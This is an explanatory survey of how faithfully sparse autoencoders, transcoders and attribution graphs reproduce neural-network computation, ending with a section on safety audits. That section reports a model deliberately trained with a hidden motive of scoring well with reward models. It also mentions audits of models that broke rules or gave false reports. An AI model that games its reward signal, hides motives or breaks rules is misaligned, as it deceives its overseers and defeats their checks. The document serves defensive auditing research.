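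A large effect is not necessarily evidence against an SAE. If the SAE has learned the directions that the network uses but gets the latents' values slightly wrong, its error lies entirely along directions that later layers read. Such an error can change the output more than a random error of the same length, which is almost perpendicular to each of those directions. Under this explanation, nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than noise. But when Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each, some were about as harmful as a typical random point and others were far worse.

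An activation may also contain more than its latents' directions and values. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations made by adding up SAE latents. They behaved more like real activations when they matched statistical and geometric properties of real combinations of latents, but they still lacked the plateaus.

### Replacing every MLP at once

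Gurnee replaced activations one layer at a time. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 17 MLPs in an 18-layer language model (the first layer has no MLP) with the output of a cross-layer transcoder. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million latents in total, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts from varied text like that used to train language models, and kept only those on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. The match would probably be higher on unfiltered text. The match improved as the transcoders got larger, and cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer with the same total number of latents.

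A 50% match is compatible with good results at each layer. If each replacement alone preserved the most likely token 96% of the time, and failures were independent, all 17 together would preserve it $0.96^{17} \approx 50\%$ of the time. Real failures are not independent, because earlier transcoders distort the inputs of later ones, but the calculation shows that a test of one layer is weak evidence about a model in which every layer has changed.

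### Error terms that make the match exact

A stand-in that picks a different token on half the prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore explain answers with the single-prompt stand-in described earlier, which they call a local replacement model. Besides freezing attention and normalisation, it corrects each MLP's reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ with an error term:

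$$\tilde{y}^\ell = \hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell, \qquad \varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell_{\text{orig}} - \hat{y}^\ell_{\text{orig}}$$

The subscript marks values from the original model's run on that prompt. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match perfectly on that prompt, because the error term would then be the whole MLP output.

Since $\varepsilon^\ell$ stays constant, it cancels out of any prediction about what happens when something changes. Suppose that a layer outputs $3x$ for positive $x$, that $x = 3$ on the prompt, and that two transcoders both output 6 where the layer outputs 9:

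| | Output at $x=3$ | Error term | Corrected output at $x=3$ | Corrected output at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer, $3x$ | 9 | none | 9 | 3 |
| Transcoder computing $2x$ | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Transcoder computing $3x-3$ | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The transcoders have equal errors on the prompt, and both match the layer exactly after correction. But if an experimenter lowers $x$ to 1, only the transcoder with the correct slope predicts the result.

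Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the model arrived at one token. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's token vectors, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. As with single-layer transcoders, the weight of an edge between two latents is the earlier latent's value times the strength of their connection, but the connection now also includes routes through the frozen attention. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, the weights of the edges into a latent sum exactly to its input before the threshold. A full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

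Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The original MLP computed the missing part of its output from something earlier in the network, but the graph doesn't show what. If 40% of a latent's input comes from error nodes, the graph doesn't explain where that 40% came from. The share of influence that passes through error nodes is therefore more informative than the exact match in output.

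*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports where latents get their input in FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. Its early layers process image and text in separate streams, and each graph traces the input to one latent. For a latent in the image stream, earlier latents supplied 46% of the input, error nodes 30% and the network's initial inputs 12%. The rest was lost when weak nodes and edges were dropped. For a latent in the text stream, earlier latents supplied 84%. The 30% partly reflects a limited computing budget, because it includes contributions from latents that the search did not have time to trace. In both streams, the local replacement model reproduced the original output.

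### Testing the graphs on the original model

Because the match in output is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing latents in the original model and checking whether later latents and the output responded as the graph implied. They usually flipped the sign of a group of related latents.

In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed latents for each word activating latents for its first letter, which promoted "DAG". Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed the latents for its first letter, as expected from the graph. The graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" had two separate routes to "basketball", one from the name and one from the word "sport". Suppressing either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other route.

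A sharper test used the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. According to the graph, one route computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When the experimenters suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the size estimate barely changed and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits.

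The experimenters judge the results qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. The tests were lenient in some ways. The experimenters held attention patterns at their original values, so effects that work by redirecting attention could not appear. In the acronym example, they also chose the range of layers for each intervention by its effect on the answer, so the reported effects are close to the largest available. A latent that tends to be active alongside a concept might influence the output even if the graph showed the wrong route.

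Mazur and colleagues ran a control for that last possibility. FLUX.1 tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies a white one. They suppressed a latent for red and three others, chosen either from the attribution graph or because they were often active at the same time as the red latent. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the latents chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, against 76.7% for the co-active latents, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images against 21.7%. But these figures rely on one human annotator's labels, and when a vision-language model labelled the same images, the difference in damage shrank to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. For choosing which latents to suppress, the graph was only a little better than co-activation.

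### Why one replacement model matched 98.7% of the time

Some replacement models appear to do far better than 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a separate transcoder for each MLP in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts, and the average KL divergence was only 0.0004.

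Their test was much narrower. They studied how a model manages stored facts about a user, which involves extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with them, and answering questions from them. They used 50 prompts for each task, so 98.7% means 148 out of 150. Every prompt ended in a fixed fragment of structured text, and they tested only the next token. In the second task, that token begins one of four commands: add, update, delete or none.

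A model's predictions on such prompts can be very confident, and it takes a larger error to change a confident prediction than an uncertain one. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% and the next most likely has 2%, their scores differ by $\ln(0.95/0.02) \approx 3.9$. If the probabilities are 30% and 25%, the scores differ by only 0.18. An error that shifts the scores by 0.5 in favour of the less likely token would change the top prediction only in the 30% and 25% case. Ameisen and colleagues had removed the confident cases from their test.

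Mao and colleagues also do not say whether their test included error terms. Their graphs use local replacement models, which do include them. If the test included them too, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and rounding in low-precision arithmetic could explain the tiny remaining divergence.

This matters for one of the study's main findings. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, switching off the ten latents that recurred most in the graphs for extracting facts had no more effect than switching off random ones. In models with 4 billion parameters or more, switching off the top ten had a clear effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that the smallest model lacks a detectable circuit for this task, and cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument fails if the match was due to error terms. Even if it wasn't, the computation might be spread over more than ten latents.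 In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect grew from 0.22 to 0.36 when they switched off 100 latents instead of 10.

### How errors build up across layers

An image classifier makes it easier to see what happens as more layers are replaced, because accuracy provides a simple score. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, worked with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for the names of the possible classes. The network has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and processes an image as a set of patches plus one extra "class token" that collects information for the final answer. The experimenters trained cross-layer transcoders on the original network's activations, then let each run on whatever the previous replacements produced:

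| MLPs replaced | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| Layers 10–11 | 61.2% | 80.6% |
| Layers 7–11 | 62.1% | 80.4% |
| Layers 3–11 | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 layers | 51.1% | 68.9% |

On CIFAR-100, the transcoders explained an average of 91% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. This figure was at least 96% at layer 0 and lowest around layers 7 to 9, at about 86%. Yet replacing layers 7 to 11 did not hurt performance, which dropped only when the replacement began at an earlier layer. The size of the error at each layer was therefore a poor predictor of how much the replacement hurt performance. An error in an early layer passes through more layers before the output, and each of them can enlarge it, as the layer-by-layer bound allows.

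When Chatzoudis and colleagues used transcoders to replace the MLP outputs for the class token alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still 61.7% even with replacements in all 12 layers. The original MLPs still processed the patches, so attention could bring the class token mostly accurate information at each layer. It could no longer do so when transcoders processed the patches too.

This experiment does not fully separate the build-up of errors from the importance of early layers. A cleaner test would compute every reconstruction from the original network's activations and insert them all at once. Any further drop in accuracy when the transcoders run on each other's outputs would then come from their distorted inputs. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers become correct and others become wrong. It rose slightly when transcoders replaced layers 7 to 11, so some of the network's answers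 must have changed.

When transcoders replaced all 12 layers, separate transcoders for each layer kept 53.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 70.1% on ImageNet-100, slightly more than cross-layer transcoders did. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders did better in a language model, so which design works better on distorted inputs may depend on the network.

In diffusion models, errors can also build up across steps, because the same network runs repeatedly and each step starts from the result of the last. Mazur and colleagues designed their experiments to avoid this. When they changed a latent, they replaced only the corresponding MLP with a transcoder and left the rest of the network unaltered. Their interventions therefore test individual latents and provide little evidence about whether the model would still generate the right image if transcoders replaced all its MLPs.

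### Training for the output

If the aim is to preserve the model's output, one can train for it directly. Dan Braun and colleagues did this in 2024 with end-to-end SAEs, which Lee and Heimersheim compared with ordinary ones. An end-to-end SAE is still sparse, but its training loss replaces reconstruction error with behavioural divergence:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) + \lambda\,S(z)$$

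The symbols are defined as before. In the earlier example, where the next layer reads $u + 100v$, this new loss would favour keeping exactly that combination. To that extent, it improves the description by making it keep what the network uses.

The loss also permits a shortcut. For questions like the earlier one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, an SAE at an early layer could learn to write a direction that already promotes "Austin". The output would match the original network's, but the latents would represent a step that the network takes only later.

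Braun and colleagues' preferred version therefore adds a penalty for changes in the activations of later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) + \lambda\,S(z) + \beta \sum_{k>\ell} \lVert x_k - \tilde{x}_k \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_k$ is the original activation at layer $k$, and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the activation there when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at layer $\ell$. The premature "Austin" would now raise the loss, because it would change the activations at the layers in between. This is close to the closure test that compares a layer's effect on an activation with its effect on the reconstruction, but it compares activations instead of codes.

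Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end latents have more effect on the model's output than those of an ordinary SAE. They took latents that were inactive in a given text, pushed GPT-2's activations along each latent's direction, and measured the change in output. At about 30 active latents per token, the directions from the plain end-to-end SAE had the least effect. Those from the version with the extra penalty had less effect than the ordinary SAE's for small pushes, and the gap narrowed for larger ones. This is only weak evidence against end-to-end latents being better, because a strong effect doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. Lee and Heimersheim also point out that comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at that number.

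They also scaled up each SAE's error to see how the output would respond. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence rose much as it did for differences between unrelated activations. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then climbed steeply. Two activations at that layer are typically about 82 apart, so 50 is a large error. End-to-end training appears to move the error into directions that have little effect on the output up to a point. An experimenter who then changes latents and adds further error may push the activation past that point, where good scores on ordinary text don't show how the output will respond.

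Another approach leaves the SAE alone and changes the language model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) used low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a network, to adjust a model around a frozen SAE. It adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and $B$ has only 4 columns, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The method removed 30–55% of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE. If the SAE raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.20, adaptation would bring it down to between 2.09 and 2.14.

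Adapting the model's weights does not make the SAE a better description of the original model. If the adapted weights all come after the SAE, each activation has the same code and the same reconstruction error as before. The later layers have learned to work without the information the SAE discarded, or to estimate it from the remaining latents.

The adapted model with the SAE left in place is a different model from the original, and a more transparent one. When reconstructions replace the residual stream at every token, the later layers receive information only through the latents, so the latents' values determine the output and no error term is needed. An auditor could use this only if the developer deployed the adapted model and accepted the loss that adaptation had not recovered. Even then, how the later layers compute an answer from the latents would remain uninterpreted.

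## Whether stand-ins reproduce the mechanism as well as the output

When all the layers of a stand-in are trained to match the same final output, a later layer can learn to correct an earlier layer's mistakes. Suppose that one layer of the original network outputs $v$ and the next multiplies its input by 100. A stand-in whose first layer outputs $v + 0.01$ and whose second layer computes $100x - 1$ has an error of only 0.01 between the layers and none in the final output, $100v$. But feeding the output of the original's first layer into the stand-in's second layer gives $100v - 1$, which shows that the stand-in divides the computation differently between its layers.

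### Swapping layers with the original

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built this kind of swap into training. They studied language models that developers had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. Their transcoder adapter $T$ runs beside an MLP from the model before fine-tuning and learns the change that fine-tuning made:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

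The training loss penalises errors in the activations after each layer, divergence in the output, and large latent values. A further "bridging" term penalises divergence from the tuned model's output when the early layers of either model feed into the late layers of the other.

When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging term, the error in the activations stayed very low, but swapping layers made the output diverge more. The effect was largest when stand-in layers replaced the last part of the tuned model, where they received activations from the original's early layers instead of the stand-in layers they had trained with. Compensation like that in the example would produce this pattern, though the experiment did not test for it directly. With the bridging term, swapping in some of the stand-in's layers always caused less divergence than swapping in all of them, which is evidence against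 heavy compensation.

The tests covered only a few mixtures: the first few layers, the last few, or a single one. A 28-layer model has $2^{28}$ possible mixtures, about 268 million. Adapters also have an easier task than ordinary transcoders. They needed 0.1 to 10 active latents per token, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical transcoder, so their success is weak evidence about stand-ins for whole MLPs.

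Hu and colleagues also tested an adapter's latents on the fine-tuned model it imitates. They traced that model's habit of writing "Wait" to 5,623 of the adapter's 229,000 latents. Removing these from the adapter cut the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. They then subtracted the same latents' output from the fine-tuned model. If the adapter had captured the fine-tuning change exactly, this would have had the same effect as removing the latents from the adapter, but subtracting at full strength made the text incoherent. Subtracting at half strength shortened the model's answers, as expected, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. The latents therefore influence the fine-tuned model in the predicted direction, but they don't exactly reproduce what fine-tuning added.

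### Comparing derivatives

Comparing Jacobians, as Olah did in a toy model, tests a layer directly, while swapping layers still tests it by its effect on the output.

The comparison is also relevant to closure. If the input moves slightly in a direction perpendicular to every active latent's encoder, the transcoder's code stays the same. If the MLP's output still changes, the code does not determine that output.

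*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports this comparison for six of Google's published transcoders, two each for the versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The measure, Jacobian alignment, treats each Jacobian as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{ij} (J_{\mathrm{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\mathrm{TC}})_{ij}}{\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}}\rVert_F\,\lVert J_{\mathrm{TC}}\rVert_F}$$

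The similarity measure is 1 if the two matrices are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The experimenters averaged it over tokens from 64 passages of web text.

At layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the alignment was about 0.3. Even with the best possible rescaling, the transcoder's Jacobian therefore accounts for only about $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the sum of squared entries in the MLP's Jacobian.

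Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a transcoder with about 47 active latents per token can't match the full matrix of an MLP with 10,240 neurons. A fairer comparison is with the MLP itself, keeping only as many of its most active neurons as the transcoder has active latents. In the late layers, this reduced MLP aligned better than all six transcoders, by 0.1 to 0.2, without any training. It also came most of the way to the best alignment possible at that sparsity.

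Nearly all of the transcoders' alignment came from latents that copy single neurons. The experimenters counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron. At layer 22, using only the copies gave the same alignment as using all the latents, about 0.3, while using only the non-copies gave about 0.05. Across the six transcoders, the non-copies reached only around 0.1 in most layers. Under a slightly looser threshold, copies make up 9% of the latents at layer 22 but 64% of latent activations. Two-thirds of the way through the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures are 37% and 83%.

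A latent can match the Jacobian of several neurons without being a copy of any of them. Suppose three neurons have perpendicular encoders of equal length and the same decoder. A single latent that reads the sum of their inputs has a cosine of 0.58 with each encoder, too low to count as a copy, yet its Jacobian can match their combined Jacobian perfectly when all three neurons are on. The transcoders contain some latents like this, including ones for the colour red that each combine two to four neurons, but these latents add little to the total.

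The other latents can still describe the text accurately without being steps in the MLP's computation. In the first six layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, the experimenters looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, such as "social security". The example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for the best neuron.

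With a linear correction trained for each layer, replacement models built from sparse neurons had lower KL divergence than those built from transcoders, but a higher fraction of variance unexplained. The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, which gave the neurons an advantage because the transcoders had no such training. In attribution graphs, error nodes accounted for less of the influence with Google's transcoders than with the neurons.

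### What agreement at sampled points leaves open

An alignment of 0.3 suggests that a transcoder does not reproduce the MLP's mechanism well, but it does not measure how badly closure fails. The cosine weights every input direction equally, while ordinary activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A mismatch in a direction along which activations never vary on text would not break closure on text, though it could make predictions about interventions wrong. Some of the MLP's Jacobian may also be interference, which Olah argued a good transcoder should not copy.

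High alignment would not show that a stand-in reproduces the mechanism either. Suppose a layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and a stand-in computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2)$. If every sampled input is below 2, their values and derivatives agree on the whole sample, but setting $x$ to 3 gives 3 from the layer and 4 from the stand-in. The exact lumping condition avoids this problem because it constrains the Jacobian at every state. The cosine also ignores scale, so a stand-in whose derivatives are all twice the layer's scores a perfect 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests only derivatives, so it does not establish whether the stand-ins are faithful under interventions.

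### Different mechanisms with the same score

Ranking neurons by how active they are, as the sparse-neuron comparison did, also has a flaw. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 moves the neuron up the ranking without changing the function the network computes.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tests methods of simplifying networks by whether they reproduce the mechanism as well as the output. Pruning, which removes neurons to make a network smaller, amounts to replacing each removed neuron with a constant that the next layer's bias can absorb. A more flexible method replaces the neuron with a constant plus a weighted sum of the remaining neurons. Both methods produce a smaller network that is also a causal abstraction of the original, and researchers can test that abstraction with interchange interventions.

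Asiaee's replacement-risk theorem estimates the damage. If $\delta$ is the vector of changes that the replacement makes to the removed neurons' values on one input, the estimated rise in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\,\big]$$

where $g$ holds the first derivatives of the loss with respect to those neurons and $H$ the second derivatives. Several known pruning methods are special cases. If $g$ is zero and $H$ treats all neurons alike, the best constant is a neuron's average value and the damage is proportional to its variance, which gives variance-based pruning. If the goal is to preserve the output scores, and these depend linearly on the neuron, the damage is the variance times the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights.

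| Neuron | Variance | Length of outgoing weights | Variance × squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, rescaled by 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

Variance alone ranks A above B, but a rescaling that does not change the network's behaviour reverses that order. The combined score ranks B first before and after the rescaling.

Asiaee rescaled 256 neurons in an image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each score to select the best half before and after rescaling. The combined score selected the same neurons both times. With variance, the overlap between the two halves (the neurons in both as a share of those in either) was 0.35, about the same as for random halves. Without rescaling, though, the two scores chose about equally well. Under interchange interventions, the reduced networks gave the original network's answer 67.5% of the time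 with the combined score and 66.6% with variance.

Once a stand-in has been fine-tuned, its accuracy is no evidence that it kept the parts the original relied on. Asiaee pruned part of a small vision transformer in six ways and then fine-tuned each version. All six ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original's 84.6% accuracy, including one that had fallen below 5% before fine-tuning. The highest accuracy, 85.3%, came from removing neurons at random.

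The experiments did not include SAEs or transcoders, but the rescaling argument also applies to an SAE trained on an MLP's hidden neurons. The SAE minimises squared error, so rescaling the neurons changes which of them it reproduces best. This rescaling does not affect a transcoder, because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input.

A second theorem connects errors in the output scores with agreement after interventions. The margin is the gap between the original's highest score and its second highest. If no score is off by as much as half the margin, the top answer cannot change. Let $D$ be the average squared length of the error in the scores, over the tested interventions. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, the two models agree on at least a fraction

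$$1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

of those interventions. With $\gamma = 2$, an error of $D = 0.05$ guarantees 95% agreement. But if a language model gives its two likeliest tokens probabilities of 30% and 25%, the margin is only 0.18, and the same guarantee needs $D$ to be about 0.0004. The theorem is therefore of most use when the original is confident.

### Confidence bounds, and what they cover

Experimenters can estimate agreement only from a sample of interventions, and many watch the results come in and stop when they look good. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides bounds that remain valid even when experimenters do this. The evaluator must first declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. The bounds then apply to the average score over those two distributions.

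For a fixed number of tests $n$, a standard inequality puts the true average within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the observed one, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 0.019. A simple bound that allows for checking after every test is wider, at 0.046.

In Asiaee's preferred method, an imaginary gambler tests each candidate value of the true average by betting on each new score at odds that would be fair if that candidate were correct. If the candidate is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. We can therefore discard any candidate against which the gambler has done so, and the remaining candidates form a 95% interval at every moment. The interval shrinks quickly when the scores vary little, and the method cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

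Asiaee applied this to a handwritten-digit classifier with one layer reduced from 512 to 256 neurons. In each intervention, each remaining neuron's value had probability $p$ of being replaced with a value from another image.

| Method of reduction | Agreement at $p = 0.1$ | Tests to certify at least 90% | Agreement at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| Weighted sums of other neurons | 98.4% | 93 | 55.9% |
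| Random pruning | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |

None of the reduced networks received a 90% certificate at $p = 0.5$, so a certificate for mild swaps does not carry over to severe ones.

The certificate covers only an average, so it can hold even when there are rare failures. Evaluators can look for these by sampling suspected failures more often and weighting them less in the average, so that it still describes the declared distribution. In one case, this raised the number of tests needed for a certificate from 64 to 131.

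A certificate also does not identify a unique mechanism. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested sets of attention heads on sentences where the model must predict who received something. Restoring a set of 13 heads in a corrupted run recovered about 97% of the correct behaviour, and restoring a set of 3 recovered about 96%. Both sets were certified as recovering at least 95%. Asiaee therefore offers the method only for estimating a score, not for establishing that an explanation captures the right causal structure.

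### Training the stand-in again

A different check needs no interventions. If the latents are the network's own features, a second training run should find the same ones.

EleutherAI trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximize cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. Only 53% of latents met this standard. Adding a third SAE reduced the share of the first SAE's latents with no match in any other run from 47% to 35%. Wider SAEs had a smaller share of latents in common. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so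 interpretability doesn't indicate that a latent will recur in another run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the same Llama 3 8B data shared 30% of their features. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

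Short training explains some of the disagreement between runs. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, to 0.73, or 2.4 times the level for random directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that agreement between runs on when latents are active lags behind agreement on their directions.

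In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on Gemma 2, the SAEs trained on less data had reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of latents passed a matching test like EleutherAI's at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Moderately similar latents can respond to unrelated topics. In one such pair, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematics and code. In two of the three pairs they describe, the latents also have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree even less.

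Transcoders have the same problem. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that when a TopK transcoder on Gemma 3 was trained again with another seed, 9,800 of its 32,000 latents recurred, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred. But with JumpReLU transcoders of 262,000 latents, about 67,000 recurred, and at least 54,000 of those were not copies of neurons. Training can therefore find many repeatable latents that are not copies of neurons, but nobody has yet explained what they represent.

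### Whether unstable latents share a stable subspace

Two runs might learn different latents that together represent the same part of the activation. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the same plane as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, although no direction appears in both pairs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for this reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, varying only the SAEs' starting weights. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The decoder directions of the unstable latents together occupied fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones. The main dimensions from one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well.

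An artificial example shows how this could happen. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane within it. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A latent for the crowded plane recurred across runs only about a quarter of the time, even though different runs found similar planes.

In GPT-2 itself, the shared subspace is far less compact. The unstable latents had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the space's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would contain 62% of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their evidence supports one possible cause of instability but does not prove that it applies to every unstable latent.

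They also found that removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But this is an average over ordinary text, and unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the test could miss a latent that matters in rare cases.

For closure, a subspace that is stable across runs might be enough. An exact linear lumping depends only on the row space of $L$, so replacing its rows with linearly independent combinations of them loses nothing. But an SAE's code is not linear. It is also determined by the encoder and its thresholds, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared decoders. A stable subspace is also not enough for an explanation that names individual latents. If one run has a latent along $(1, 0)$ and another has latents along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, a claim that the first run's latent causes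 a refusal has no direct counterpart in the second run.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design made a larger difference. With the older penalty on the sum of the latents' values, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but reconstruction was worse. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder's single step with a separate search for the best sparse code for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this made the latents' directions 17.6% more consistent between seeds, and their values 35.9% more consistent, than the average of six SAE designs. At least some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from how SAEs compute their codes, not from the network under study.

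## What safety audits can conclude from sparse autoencoder features

Safety auditors use SAEs to find suspicious behaviour, to test what causes it, and sometimes to argue that a model has no dangerous tendency. These uses require very different things of the latents. If an active latent leads an auditor to a transcript in which the model broke a rule, the transcript is itself evidence, even if the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. If no latent for deception is active, the argument that the model is not being deceptive depends on the SAE having such a latent and on deception reliably activating it.

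### Finding a planted motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden motive and then ask auditors to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. The habits all came from one motive, which was to score well with reward models, the networks that rate answers during training. Three teams, whose tools included SAEs, found the motive, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

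Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools worked in this game by helping auditors trace the odd habits back to the training data that had instilled the motive. A real audit may lack this advantage, because such data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

Anthropic therefore repeated the game without access to that data, using a new tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two copies of a language model. One copy, the activation verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. Auditors found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

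A tool with that success rate can find a problem but can't rule one out, since about 85% of the audits missed a motive that was there. At a success rate of 13%, twenty independent attempts would include at least one success about 94% of the time, but the auditor would still have to tell two or three right answers from about seventeen wrong ones.

NLA text can also be wrong. In one example, it included the false claim that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". An auditor can check that kind of claim against the input, but a false claim about what the model is thinking is much harder to catch. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, which SAEs can do with little compute.

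### Latents in three published audits

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic added attribution graphs in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and described monitoring latents throughout training in the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026).

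| Model | Read from latents | Tested by intervention | SAE error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Which concepts became more active on safety tests during training | Inhibiting ten latents and four other directions | "Stable" across versions, no figures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Possible reasons for false reports, refusals and distressed reasoning | Inhibiting four directions that did not come from an SAE | "Stable" across versions, no figures |
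| Claude Mythos Preview | Warning signs in training transcripts, and what was active when the model broke rules | Steering with latents and with directions for emotions and character traits | None |

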